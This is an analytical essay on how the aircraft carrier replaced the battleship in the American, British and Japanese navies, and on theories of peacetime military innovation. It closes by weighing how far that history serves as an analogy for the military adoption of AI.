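# The Shift from Battleships to Aircraft Carriers as an Analogy for Military AI Adoption

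## How did the aircraft carrier displace the battleship?

Between 1919 and 1944, the aircraft carrier replaced the battleship as the main ship in the strongest navies' fleets. The change was slow in peacetime, when the American, British and Japanese navies experimented with carriers, and then fast during the Pacific war of 1941–45. Scholars of military innovation have studied the shift ever since, because the three navies had much the same technology but used it with unequal success. Writers on military artificial intelligence now cite it, usually as a warning that armed services cling to the weapons they know.

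A battleship was a heavily armoured ship with a main battery of large guns, and its main purpose was to sink other battleships. Navies classed it as a capital ship, one of the ships whose number and power determined who commanded the sea, and most planners expected a single large gun battle between two lines of battleships to decide a naval war. A carrier was a thinly protected floating airfield whose weapon was its aircraft. The naval treaty that five powers signed at Washington in 1922 legally excluded carriers from the category of capital ships. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) defines a capital ship as a warship, "not an aircraft carrier", of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches. It defines a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft, which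 can take off from it and land on it. American officers were already arguing over whether the carrier might become a capital ship in practice.

### Eyes for the guns

Navies first took aircraft to sea to make battleships more effective. Naval guns could by then fire farther than the men aiming them could see, and an observer in the air could report where the shells were falling. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) points out that another ship could do this only by exposing itself to enemy fire. Navies also wanted aircraft for scouting, which the British fleet lacked at the battle of Jutland in 1916. On later occasions, German airships gave their own fleet enough warning to avoid a fight. A few officers wanted aircraft to attack enemy ships directly. Henry Mustin, a gunnery expert who ran the US Navy's flying school at Pensacola, was proposing this before 1917.

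Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, which entered service in 1918. The US Navy had no carrier. In a cable of April 1919, McKean (1919), a rear admiral in Washington, reported that the General Board, the senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy on what ships to build, wanted substitute carriers "at earliest possible date", without waiting for Congress to authorise a proper one. That summer the Board called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet", according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. Congress approved converting a coal ship, which joined the fleet in 1922 as USS Langley.

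### Mitchell's bombs and the Washington treaty

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service wanted a single independent air force on the British model, and he argued for it by publicly attacking the battleship. *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) traces the dispute through the Navy's files. In November 1920 the Navy set off explosive charges on the old battleship Indiana to measure the damage, and had aircraft drop dummy bombs to see how many would hit. Mitchell called the trial a fraud and forced a second one, with live bombs and in front of spectators. In the summer of 1921 his aircraft sank the surrendered German battleship Ostfriesland with seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit the ship directly, but the underwater explosions broke open its hull.

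Mitchell's bombing test was impressive to watch but poorly controlled. The ship lay still and nobody aboard fired back. Mitchell's men also kept bombing past an agreed stopping point, so naval engineers lost their chance to inspect the damage. The joint Army and Navy report noted that, as far as anyone knew, no aircraft able to carry such a powerful bomb had ever flown from a carrier. The report kept the battleship as the main capital ship, and added that the carrier, even at that stage of its development, was essential to an efficient fleet.

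Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College at Newport, told a congressional committee in February 1921 that a fleet without adequate aviation would easily lose to one that had it, and suggested turning six unfinished battleships into carriers. That same year, Congress set up the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics under Rear Admiral William Moffett. The bureau drew up requirements for new aircraft, prepared the aviation budget and controlled pilot training (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*).

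The Washington treaty then unintentionally helped the carrier. It halted construction of nearly all new capital ships for ten years and required the United States to scrap thirteen that it was building. It also allowed each signatory to save money by finishing two hulls that would otherwise be scrapped as carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy chose the battle cruisers Lexington and Saratoga, whose engines could drive them at 33 knots. The treaty also capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 81,000 for Japan.

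### War games and USS Langley

Before Lexington and Saratoga entered service in late 1927, the Navy simulated carrier battles on the floor of the War College. Officers moved model ships whose speed, strength and gunnery were based on known figures for real ships, and umpires applied the rules. When a congressman asked Sims whether his colleagues shared his faith in aircraft, Sims answered that the College would give one side a carrier fleet and the other a battleship fleet and "play the thing out".

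Horwood and Price reconstruct a war game from January 1925 in which an American fleet with two large carriers fought a British fleet with six small ones. Both sides meant to use their aircraft for scouting and spotting. After 87 moves no carrier had sunk, but bombs had wrecked the flight decks of both American carriers, while all six British carriers were still working. This air battle decided the gun battle that followed, because the British could correct their gunfire at ranges where the Americans were shooting blind.

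According to van Tol, the College concluded from such games that carriers strike in pulses, because their aircraft leave and return in groups. It also concluded that the side that strikes first has a great advantage and should target the enemy's carrier first, and that a carrier's striking power is measured by the number of aircraft it can have in the air at once.

Captain Joseph Reeves, head of the College's tactics department, tried that last idea at sea. In October 1925 he took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons, with Langley as his test ship, and found that the ship had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, attributes this to Langley's use of the British practice, which required an empty deck for every landing. Each aircraft had to stop, roll onto the lift and go below before the next could land, while the others circled and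 burned fuel. To take invented figures, if returning pilots have thirty minutes of fuel left and each landing occupies the deck for five minutes, six aircraft can land safely, but if each landing takes ninety seconds, twenty can.

Reeves's crews cut the interval by leaving aircraft on deck. After landing, each aircraft moved forward to a deck park, where a crash barrier protected it from the next one to land. Specialised handling teams wore jerseys of different colours to show their roles. By February 1926 Langley could keep sixteen aircraft in the air, and a year later twenty-two. The deck park also let the ship carry more aircraft than the hangar could hold. In April 1928 Langley sailed for Hawaii with forty-two aboard, thirty-six of them on the flight deck. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* reports that some of the longer-serving aviators had thought the new methods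 dangerous, so not all the caution came from battleship men. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) credits the War College's gaming with an enormous and perhaps decisive part in the Navy's transformation. The Langley trials are the clearest case of a wargame result changing how sailors worked on deck.

### The fleet problems

From 1923 to 1940 the Navy also held yearly exercises, called fleet problems, in which much of the fleet divided into two sides and fought a mock campaign. The two big carriers first took part in January 1929, when one side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, proposed sending Saratoga ahead on a wide detour with a single cruiser. Saratoga launched its aircraft before dawn, about 140 miles from the canal. Naval History and Heritage Command counts seventy aircraft in the strike, and Wildenberg counts eighty-three.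 The aircraft reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed.

The carriers' vulnerability in the exercise gets less attention in popular accounts. Defending battleships found Saratoga in foggy weather soon after the launch and "sank" it, and a submarine then "sank" it again. Lexington, on the defending side, had already blundered to within fifteen miles of enemy battleships, and the umpires didn't rule it sunk only because they wanted to keep it in the exercise. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the attackers, thought the canal worth the loss of a carrier. The fleet's commander, Admiral Henry Wiley, worried about how exposed the carriers had been, and the morning's events supported both views.

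In the 1930 exercises, the Navy treated the carrier, with its cruisers and destroyers, as "a complete tactical unit", a fast striking force in its own right, according to the service's magazine, Naval Aviation News. In exercises over the next few years, Lexington and Saratoga hunted each other repeatedly, and whichever struck first usually won. By the mid-1930s American aviators assumed that their first job was to find and wreck the enemy's flight decks, and the Navy developed the scout bomber, a new type of aircraft, for this purpose. The admirals as a group were slower to draw conclusions. Official reports on the exercises dwelt more on operational faults than on strategic promise, according to *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026), and the main fleet plan still ended in a battleship action.

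### Why the battleship kept first place

Carrier aircraft of the 1920s could not reliably sink a battleship. Their bombs were too weak, and the aircraft could not lift heavier ones. A torpedo could sink one, but the pilot had to fly low and slowly towards a ship full of anti-aircraft guns, which van Tol calls almost suicidal. Wildenberg reports that American airmen disliked the torpedo for this reason and kept some torpedo squadrons only because they had no bomb that could pierce four inches of hardened deck armour.

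The General Board had pressed for carriers in 1919, but in the early 1920s it warned that it would be "the height of unwisdom" for a sea power to change its practice on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". The Board wanted new weapons proven before the Navy rebuilt its fleet around them, though its wording reads badly now.

The value of carriers was hard to prove with so few of them. Money was short throughout the 1920s, and the treaty capped carrier tonnage, so nobody could practise with carriers in large groups. Van Tol doubts that the treaty itself deprived the Navy of many carriers, since Congress was unwilling to pay for more, and without the treaty Lexington and Saratoga would have become battle cruisers. He also finds no record that the War College gamed the use of many carriers together in the 1930s. The shortage of ships cannot explain this, because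 games did not require ships.

Enthusiasm for aviation could also lead to mistakes. Lexington and Saratoga had used up 66,000 tons of the American allowance at more than $40 million each. That left 69,000 tons, enough for exactly five ships of 13,800 tons, and in 1927 a Navy panel called the Taylor Board recommended five small carriers of what became the Ranger design. Supporters of aviation backed the idea. As Tangredi notes, Moffett argued that many small ships gave more flight deck than a few big ones, and the War College staff had reached the same view after the 1925 game. U.S. Naval Institute (1928) reported that the five, with the additional aircraft the Navy was requesting, would nearly triple the fleet's air strength. Congress paid for one, and by the time it authorised another carrier, the Navy wanted ships of about 20,000 tons.

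Ranger joined the fleet in 1934 without catapults or torpedo storage. Van Tol calls the design unsatisfactory, and five of them would have filled the treaty allowance with the wrong ship. Alvey (2023), in *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact?*, thinks later historians have been unfair to it. Other front-line ships shared its faults, and in 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commanding in the Pacific, ordered it kept ready for emergency combat. This shows that Ranger was not useless, but not that five of them would have been a good purchase in 1927, before any fleet problem had tested a large carrier.

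Horwood and Price describe the Navy as a learning organisation. They reject the popular story, which owes much to Mitchell's campaign, that stubborn admirals held the carrier back until Pearl Harbor proved them wrong overnight. They may overstate the Navy's openness, since much of their evidence comes from the War College, where its most open-minded people were, and Sims did not speak for the whole service. Battleship admirals did insist in exercises that carriers stay close to the battle line, over the objections of airmen who saw speed as their best defence. But Ernest King, a former chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, was also cautious, warning in 1939 against using carriers for sustained strikes. The United States and Japan each bought both battleships and carriers, which does not fit a story of simple obstruction. Neither could afford enough carriers to settle the question, and neither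 had good enough evidence to justify giving up battleships.

### The British and Japanese courses

The Royal Navy lost its early lead in carriers. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft from 1918. The navy's carriers had been built before anyone understood what sustained flying from a deck required, so they held few aircraft, and the navy could not afford to replace them. It kept using its aircraft mainly to find the enemy fleet and spot for the guns.

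Like the United States, Japan converted two large hulls into carriers, Akagi and Kaga, but it gave each ship several flight decks. This arrangement was so awkward that both needed rebuilding in the mid-1930s. Japanese crews did not adopt the deck park (storing aircraft on the flight deck), so on the eve of war a typical Japanese carrier had 63 aircraft and no scouting squadron, while a typical American carrier had 72 aircraft. But Japan moved ahead of the United States in April 1941 by gathering its carriers into a single First Air Fleet, which the Americans had not attempted.

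### From Pearl Harbor to Task Force 58

That fleet attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and put the American Pacific battleships out of action. American carriers then became the navy's main striking force by default, in Wildenberg's phrase. Six months later, at Midway, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had conceived the Pearl Harbor attack, still hoped for a decisive gunnery battle and held three battleships far behind his carriers to fight it. Nimitz left his seven available battleships out of the battle because they would have slowed his three carriers and taken escorts he needed elsewhere. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, and the US lost one carrier.

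After Midway the United States stopped its battleship programme at the four Iowa-class ships and cancelled the larger Montana class (Wirtz, 2023, *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*). But the Navy still had to learn how to fight with carriers. Jones describes poor coordination between squadrons at Midway and worse trouble around Guadalcanal later in 1942, where carriers operated singly or in loose pairs and radio direction of their fighters was unreliable. Japan sank Wasp and Hornet in that campaign. In the spring of 1943 the Navy still had no settled guidance on how to arrange several carriers in one formation.

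New instructions in the middle of that year let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining them. By early 1944, Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher's Task Force 58 was sailing several carriers in close formation and combining radar plots into a common picture of the sky. Its fighters swept the target at dawn, and bombers followed in successive waves. American shipyards built enough carriers to make up for the shortage of the 1930s. Hone and colleagues count seventeen new large carriers, eight light ones and seventy-seven small escort carriers by the end of the war, in a navy that had begun 1939 with five first-line carriers.

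## Why did some navies make more of carriers than others?

The Royal Navy ended the First World War with more experience of flying from ships than any other navy. Twenty years later, its carriers and aircraft were well behind those of the United States and Japan. Technology alone does not explain the gap. Some scholars emphasize how each navy promoted its officers, while others emphasize politicians or the seas where each navy expected to fight.

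### Rosen's theory of peacetime innovation

The best-known explanation comes from the Harvard political scientist Stephen Rosen. In *Winning the Next War* (Rosen 1994, first published in 1991), he assumes that armed services are bureaucracies and normally don't change how they fight. He defines innovation as a change in how one of a service's main combat arms fights, or the creation of a new combat arm. A combat arm is a branch with its own weapons and way of fighting, such as the battleship force. By this definition, carrier aviation was an innovation, while better gunnery was only a reform because it improved a task the Navy already accepted.

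A service at peace gets no feedback from combat, so change has to start with an argument about a future war. According to Rosen, senior officers first notice that the conditions of such a war have changed. They work out a new theory of victory, which explains how to win that war and what forces must be able to do. They turn the theory into particular tasks that crews can practise. Then they create a promotion pathway so that officers who practise those tasks can reach senior command. A lieutenant who learns to fly needs about twenty years to become a captain, so Rosen sees the rise of the carrier as a change of generations among officers.

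In the American case, the changed conditions were largely geographical. The United States had held the Philippines since 1898 and had to plan for a Japanese attack on them. O'Neil (2003), in *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process*, estimates that securing the main island, Luzon, would have taken at least 75,000 troops, more than five times as many as the United States kept there. The Navy had no secure base west of Hawaii. Japan held most of the islands between Hawaii and the Philippines, and the Washington treaty barred the United States from strengthening Guam. Planners accepted that they would lose the Philippines at first and then have to fight their way back across the Pacific, which meant the fleet had to bring its own aircraft.

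American officers could reason this way without knowing much about the enemy, and *Winning the Next War* describes American intelligence on the Japanese navy as weak. The officers started from geography and from what aircraft could do. They then used the War College's games to work out which tasks aircraft would have to perform, the most important being to strike the enemy's carriers first.

The American case fits Rosen's account least well on the theory of victory. In 1941 the Navy had the tasks and careers he describes but only part of the theory. The fleet's main plan still ended in a battleship action, and van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944, after years of trial and error.

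### Moffett's careers for aviators

Rosen's main explanation is promotion. Ambitious junior officers in the early 1920s looked for the specialism with the best prospects, and flying was a risky career choice. Pilots could fly for only a few years, and van Tol notes that the Navy had more pilots than senior posts for them. Most aviators also served ordinary shipboard tours. They complained about their limited careers and their exclusion from command.

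Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, set out to change this as chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, a post he held from 1921 until his death in 1933. Van Tol thinks his long tenure gave him credibility with Congress and the General Board, and let him influence the promotion of younger men and protect officers such as Reeves from interference. It also gave him steady control of money for small but necessary equipment, such as engine starters and arresting gear, which might otherwise have had to compete for funding each year.

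The law that created the bureau required its chief, and at least 70 percent of its officers, to be pilots or observers. Moffett was neither, so the bureau drew up a course for "naval aviation observers", and in June 1922, aged 52, he became the first to qualify. The course was also a way to bring in other senior men. Katsuya Tsukamoto, a researcher at Japan's defence ministry, says the Navy gave promising senior officers basic training in flying and airborne operations and then transferred them to aviation. Tsukamoto adds in *Naval Air Operation* that officers made up about 90 percent of American naval pilots. A rapid increase in officers would have upset the normal order of promotion, so the Navy relied partly on reservists. From 1926 it also planned to give every new Naval Academy graduate 25 hours of flight instruction during the first year at sea.

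Congress then reserved aviation commands for people with aviation training. Van Tol dates this law to 1925, but the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* traces the rule to an act of 24 June 1926. The 1925 date probably comes from confusing the act with the Morrow Board, President Coolidge's inquiry into aviation, which reported in November 1925 and whose recommendations the act carried out. The act reserved command of air stations, flying schools and tactical flying units for aviators, and command of carriers and seaplane tenders for aviators or observers. It included observers because the Navy had trained its first pilots only about fifteen years before, and few pilots had the rank to captain a ship as large as Lexington. Each new carrier now created a captain's post that no battleship officer could take without first qualifying in aviation. The rule has been amended but is still in force.

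A legal guarantee was worth having if senior officers would otherwise have kept the best posts for officers like themselves, as the historian William McBride thinks they generally did. According to FitzSimonds's (2002) review of *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, McBride argues that capital ships have traditionally defined the Navy's organisation and culture, and that its leaders generally resist technologies that challenge the current capital ship. In his account, they want to control change and avoid handing power to people with different skills. This fits the aviators' complaints better than it fits the General Board's request for carriers in 1919 or the career of Moffett, a battleship officer who spent twelve years building a rival arm.

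Van Tol blames a narrower group, officers in important posts who were never going to become admirals. They had done well under the old system and would have no part in the new one, but the admirals they served still listened to them.

### Mitchell, Congress and the dispute with Posen

Barry Posen, another political scientist, gives politicians the larger role in military change. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the wars and argues that armed services rarely change from within. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders step in and force change, often with the help of a maverick officer who supplies the military knowledge they lack. Posen's best example is British air defence. In 1937 ministers made the Royal Air Force, which preferred bombers, give priority to fighters, and three years later the fighters won the Battle of Britain.

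Rosen reads the same episode differently. The air force had already built a system for warning of raids and directing fighters before the ministers intervened, so it could absorb radar easily. In his view, civilians can protect or speed up a change already under way, but they seldom start one that lasts, because they don't decide which officers get promoted. Officers can also comply only superficially with an order to innovate. On Rosen's account, the US Army did this when President Kennedy pressed it to prepare for counterinsurgency, and counterinsurgency service did little for an officer's career.

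Rosen has even less faith in mavericks. Billy Mitchell could publicise air power, but he had no standing among naval officers, and an outsider's attacks can make a service more resistant to the idea he is promoting.

Posen and Rosen disagree about whether the push for change comes from outside the service or from its own senior ranks. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* summarises the dispute as one between top-down change, in Posen, and bottom-up change, in Rosen. The label "bottom-up" is misleading, because the most important people in Rosen's account of the carrier are admirals.

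American events support both of them to some extent. Van Tol credits Mitchell and his friends in Congress with pushing the Navy to get working aircraft to sea by the mid-1920s. The promotion pathway, which matters most to Rosen, also depended on two acts of Congress. The inquiry that led to the second reported during Mitchell's court martial. But Tsukamoto describes Moffett also lobbying the president and other senior civilians, in his case against a separate air force. He seems to have used civilian power to get his aviators what the Navy might have been slow to give them.

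Posen was not writing about carriers, and his theory fits the British and Japanese navies poorly. British politicians intervened by creating the Royal Air Force, which hurt naval aviation. In Japan, the Navy Minister was always a serving officer and the parliament had little say in naval policy, yet the country had a first-rate carrier force by 1941. Tsukamoto thinks the lack of civilian pressure helped, because nobody could force the navy to give up its aircraft to an independent air force.

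### Three navies compared

Rosen drew mainly on American cases, but each of the seven case chapters in Murray and Millett's *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) follows one military problem through three countries. The chapter on tanks, for example, compares Britain, France and Germany, and the one on amphibious landings compares the United States, Britain and Japan. The others cover strategic bombing, close air support, carriers, submarines and radar, and three closing chapters look for patterns. This design let the editors compare services that did badly with others that faced the same problem with similar technology. A study of successes alone can't show whether the failures had the same features.

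The naval historian Geoffrey Till, in his chapter *Adopting the Aircraft Carrier* (1996), finds that policy makers in the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated how far air power would change war at sea. The British saw this least clearly and the Japanese most clearly, but the differences were "matters of degree". Rosen counts the American carrier force as a success and the British one as a failed innovation. If Till is right, the gap to explain is smaller than Rosen's contrast suggests, and the Americans were not the most far-sighted.

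In one of the closing chapters, Barry Watts and Murray attribute the American navy's success to cooperation among the Bureau of Aeronautics, the War College and the fleet. Van Tol finds no equivalent in Britain, where the Royal Navy's staff colleges had low standing and no body connected the design of ships and aircraft with how the fleet planned to fight. This explanation is compatible with Rosen's but gives less weight to promotion.

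Hindsight affects most of this work. O'Neil points out that historians usually pick a change that later proved important and trace it back to its origins. Such studies show how the change came about, but they are less useful for understanding how a service chooses among possibilities when nobody knows which will matter. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none, only failures to innovate. The five small carriers that the Taylor Board proposed in 1927 might have become a clear case of bad innovation if Congress had paid for more than the first.

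Many of these studies also had the same patron, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall thought the years after the Cold War resembled the 1920s and wanted to know how successful innovations had happened. He supported Murray and Millett's project and sponsored O'Neil's, and van Tol had served in his office. These ties help explain why the carrier gets so much attention, though they don't make the history wrong.

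### British pilots in another service

When the Royal Air Force absorbed the British navy's air arm in 1918, it took the aviators as well as the aircraft. Van Tol describes how officers who had experimented with early carrier strikes moved together into a service where promotion depended on belief in the strategic bomber. Flying over the sea was not a quick way to get promoted there. Officers who stayed in the navy had better routes to the top than aviation. In Rosen's terms, the Royal Navy had people with ideas but lacked a promotion pathway for them.

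In 1924 the government set up a Fleet Air Arm under what became known as dual control, in which the air force still oversaw the design and production of carrier aircraft. The air force consistently opposed enlarging the carriers' air groups. Money for aircraft was limited, so each one that went to sea left one fewer for the air force's own purposes.

American naval officers watched this with alarm. Horwood and Price quote from a file of arguments that the Navy compiled in 1925 for officers who dealt with the public. In it, the Navy warned that the captain of a British carrier had no authority over the flyers on board. The file was propaganda against Mitchell, so it is not a neutral guide to British practice. But fear of losing authority over their own flyers gave American admirals a reason to support Moffett's bureau, whatever they thought of carriers.

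The effects of dual control continued after it ended. The U.S. Navy's history website cites Adlam, a British naval pilot in the Second World War, who blamed senior officers with no flying experience for questionable decisions about carrier operations. He also thought the Fleet Air Arm lacked suitable aircraft until American ones arrived. One pilot's opinion is weak evidence, but Rosen's theory would predict such complaints from a navy that had not promoted aviators for twenty years.

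### Japan's promotion rules

Rosen's chain seems at first to fit Japan well. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, argues that senior Japanese officers saw that their country's security had changed, formed a new theory of victory and reorganised the navy on their own initiative. They set up a Naval Aviation Department in 1927 and created a career path for aviators. From 1928 a carrier division trained routinely with the battleship fleet. The navy also ran exercises called *sengi*, in which selected units worked on one tactic, such as dive-bombing, and shared the results with the rest of the navy.

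According to Tsukamoto, two personnel rules kept aviators few in the Japanese navy's organisation and had serious consequences for carrier aviation. The navy paid for additional people only after it had won approval for the ships and aircraft they would serve in. It was also committed to promoting its Naval Academy graduates as far as captain, which discouraged large intakes. A navy with posts for 100 captains, each held for five years, can promise the rank to only twenty graduates a year, however many pilots the fleet needs. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who led the carriers to Pearl Harbor, had made his career in torpedo warfare.

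Japan, however, fits Rosen's argument about promotion poorly. Japanese aviators had a weaker promotion pathway than the Americans, yet Till judges Japan's navy the most perceptive of the three, and it was the first to gather its carriers into one fleet. Promotion may matter less for having good ideas than for keeping a force effective through a long war, when a navy must replace the crews and leaders it loses. Rosen sat on the committee that examined Tsukamoto's thesis, so the thesis is not independent enough to settle the question in his favor.

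### Nearby bases and enemy airfields

*Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020) rejects the assumption in the organisational explanations that the British ought to have done roughly what the Americans did. It argues that a new technology has no built-in best use on which every well-run navy will converge. Britain had bases close to where it expected to fight, and its fleet faced land-based enemy aircraft in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East. On this view, the British way of using carriers was a creative answer to Britain's own problem, and it worked for the first couple of years of the war. In November 1940, for instance, aircraft from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto.

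According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2024), bombers were so fast by the later 1930s that fighters could not launch in time if they waited for lookouts to spot an attack. Ships did not yet have radar to give earlier warning, so the British relied on anti-aircraft guns and armour to protect their carriers. Armour was heavy, which meant the ships carried fewer aircraft. A navy with airfields nearby could accept that more easily than one crossing the Pacific.

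Till also gives geography great weight. In a later book, which Tsukamoto cites, he argues that the strategic environment affected naval air power more than anything else. Britain had to prepare for war with Germany, Italy and Japan, and the air raids on London in the First World War had shown that it also needed air defences at home. Till nevertheless describes the British as lagging behind, whereas the 2020 article denies that the three navies were developing along the same path.

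The timing is a problem for the geographical account. British carriers already had small air groups in the 1920s, when the peace treaty barred Germany from having an air force, and the armoured ships came only in the later 1930s. The account also fits the Pacific poorly. Japan had island bases there and built land-based bombers with a combat radius of 650 miles to attack an approaching American fleet, so the Americans too were planning to sail within reach of enemy airfields. They still preferred large air groups to armour. Japan had bases close at hand, as Britain did, but still made striking enemy ships a central task of its carriers.

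The British were using American methods by 1945, which Naval Gazing counts in favour of those methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main British carrier force was by then fighting in the Pacific, far from its bases, and the geographical account would also predict a change there.

British records from the 1920s and 1930s could settle much of the argument. They would support the organisational explanation if they show that admirals asked for larger air groups and the air force refused, and the geographical one if they show that admirals turned down available aircraft because of enemy airfields. The years after 1939 are of limited use for separating the two explanations. The Royal Navy regained control of its aviation that year while its geography stayed the same, but war began within months and the navy needed a long time to rebuild its air arm.

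Promotion records and drafts of the Morrow Board's report could help settle the disagreement between Rosen and Posen. The promotion records would show whether, after 1926, American aviators became admirals sooner than officers with similar service records who had stayed in battleships. The drafts would show where the rule on carrier commands came from. If Moffett's staff proposed it, Congress was writing into law a change that naval officers had begun, as Rosen's theory predicts. If the board imposed it on a reluctant Navy, civilians deserve more credit than Rosen gives them.

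## Does the carrier case show that armed forces will resist AI?

The carrier became a lesson for American defence policy well before anyone applied it to AI. In July 1994 Thomas Hone, Mark Mandeles and Norman Friedman completed a study of American and British carrier aviation for Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment. Van Tol turned the study into a two-part magazine article in 1997. Like Marshall, he compared the 1990s to the 1920s. In both decades there was no clear enemy to plan against, technology seemed about to change greatly, money was short and the services were quarrelling over their roles.

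Owen Daniels applied the comparison to AI while holding a fellowship named after Marshall at Georgetown University. *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) opens with American forces crossing the Pacific to confront an opponent that has attacked their outposts, then reveals that the opponent is Imperial Japan. Daniels values the case because the Navy had a particular enemy in mind, as the United States did in 2023. In the 1990s, the case had seemed relevant because the United States had no clear enemy, so writers have evidently adapted the story to the worries of their own day.

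They also draw opposite lessons from it. Daniels presents the carrier as a rare case of a dominant power keeping its position through a revolution in military affairs (RMA), a large change in warfare that combines new technology with new concepts and organisation. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, uses it as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He fears that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, which invented the carrier but used it less well than others later did. Daniels's reading is harder to defend, because Britain led in carriers in 1918.

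### Daniels's lessons

Daniels advises planning against a specific opponent, which for the Pentagon means China. American strategists had identified Japan as their main Pacific rival by 1905, and he says the Navy used real data on Japanese capabilities in its experiments. But according to Van Tol, the Navy lacked such data and usually gave Japan's aircraft the same characteristics as American ones in its wargames. From planning for Japan, the Navy mainly learned how far it would have to sail. A planner today can likewise measure the distance to Taiwan more easily than the quality of Chinese military software.

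He also wants realistic experiments, followed by honest analysis of what went wrong. Officers will learn the wrong lesson from a wargame that assumes AI always works as advertised. Van Tol notes that Moffett knowingly accepted a high rate of aircraft damage to keep peacetime training realistic. Daniels also admires Moffett's bureaucratic skill, but he gives some credit to luck. The Navy might not have had a leader like Moffett, the attack on Pearl Harbor put its battleships out of action, and risky Japanese designs and tactics helped the Americans at Midway.

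Daniels is less reliable on Japan. He writes that its navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and that an entrenched hierarchy missed the carrier's value. Tsukamoto's work on promotion partly supports the point about officers. But Till ranks the Japanese navy as the most perceptive of the three, and a hierarchy that had missed the carrier's value is unlikely to have sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor.

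To show the contrast after Midway, Daniels says that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 and the United States ninety. Ninety is far too high for the American fleet, which had more than forty carriers in late 1943, perhaps half of them converted merchant ships, according to Navy figures reported by Time magazine. King (1945), in *United States Navy at War*, counts 27 carriers and 110 escort carriers completed during the whole war. Daniels's total may include escort carriers that American yards built for Britain. In any case, shipbuilding is poor evidence of insight. King also lists 203 new submarines, 48 cruisers and eight battleships, so the carrier total mostly shows how much American industry could build.

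### The argument for resistance

Neither Daniels nor Horowitz claims that armed services always resist new ways of fighting. The popular version of the analogy does, and it needs three premises:

1. Officers whose standing rested on the battleship blocked the carrier.
2. The carrier was plainly the better weapon, so they had no good reason to block it.
3. AI stands to today's forces as the carrier stood to the battleship.

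From these it concludes that today's services will resist AI.

Battleship officers in the US Navy asked for carriers and tested them, so the claim that they blocked the carrier fits the American record badly. Aviators did meet obstacles, but the US Navy is Rosen's main example of a service that changed from within. The aviators also disagreed among themselves. Van Tol notes that some of them did not want large carriers, and that land-based naval aircraft competed with the carrier idea.

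The Royal Air Force did more than any other organisation to hold back carriers in Britain, although it was the youngest of the services and existed only because of aircraft. Van Tol argues that it could not risk making a habit of open experiment, because its independence depended on convincing others of one fixed idea, strategic bombing. The RAF was resisting a rival use of the new technology it championed. A modern drone corps or AI office could do the same.

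The carrier's superiority is clear only in hindsight, and the General Board's caution in the 1920s was reasonable on the evidence it had. Van Tol notes that in 1937 the Board opposed building carrier aircraft in large numbers because designs were improving so fast that the Navy would soon have been left with many obsolete machines. The Navy still needed enough aircraft to train pilots and run the fleet. A service that buys few of this year's drones may be making the same calculation, which an outsider could easily mistake for hostility to drones.

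### A technology without a single platform

The comparison between AI and the carrier is the weakest part of the argument. The carrier was one type of ship in one service, and it competed with another type of ship for money and first place in the fleet. AI has no such obvious competitor. Daniels concedes this, noting that saying AI has "revolutionized military operations" is much less informative than saying the carrier displaced the battleship. He expects narrower changes, such as in AI for intelligence gathering or cyber operations, and warns that software that works in one setting may fail in another.

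AI also doesn't fall naturally within a single service, whereas Moffett's bureau held all its powers within the Navy. When Daniels wrote, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked at the policy level, and the army, navy and air force were to build most of the applications, so no official in that office's position could do for AI what Moffett did for aviation.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, instead treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many activities, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies and practices change to suit it. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the plant to suit. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft from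 this category because aircraft have a narrow range of uses, but acknowledge that some scholars would include them.

They test the model on military electrification. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, better control of guns and, decades later, radar, rather than the death rays that inventors and journalists of the 1890s expected. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented scores of electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Progress was slow even where the uses were clear. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, by making factories more productive.

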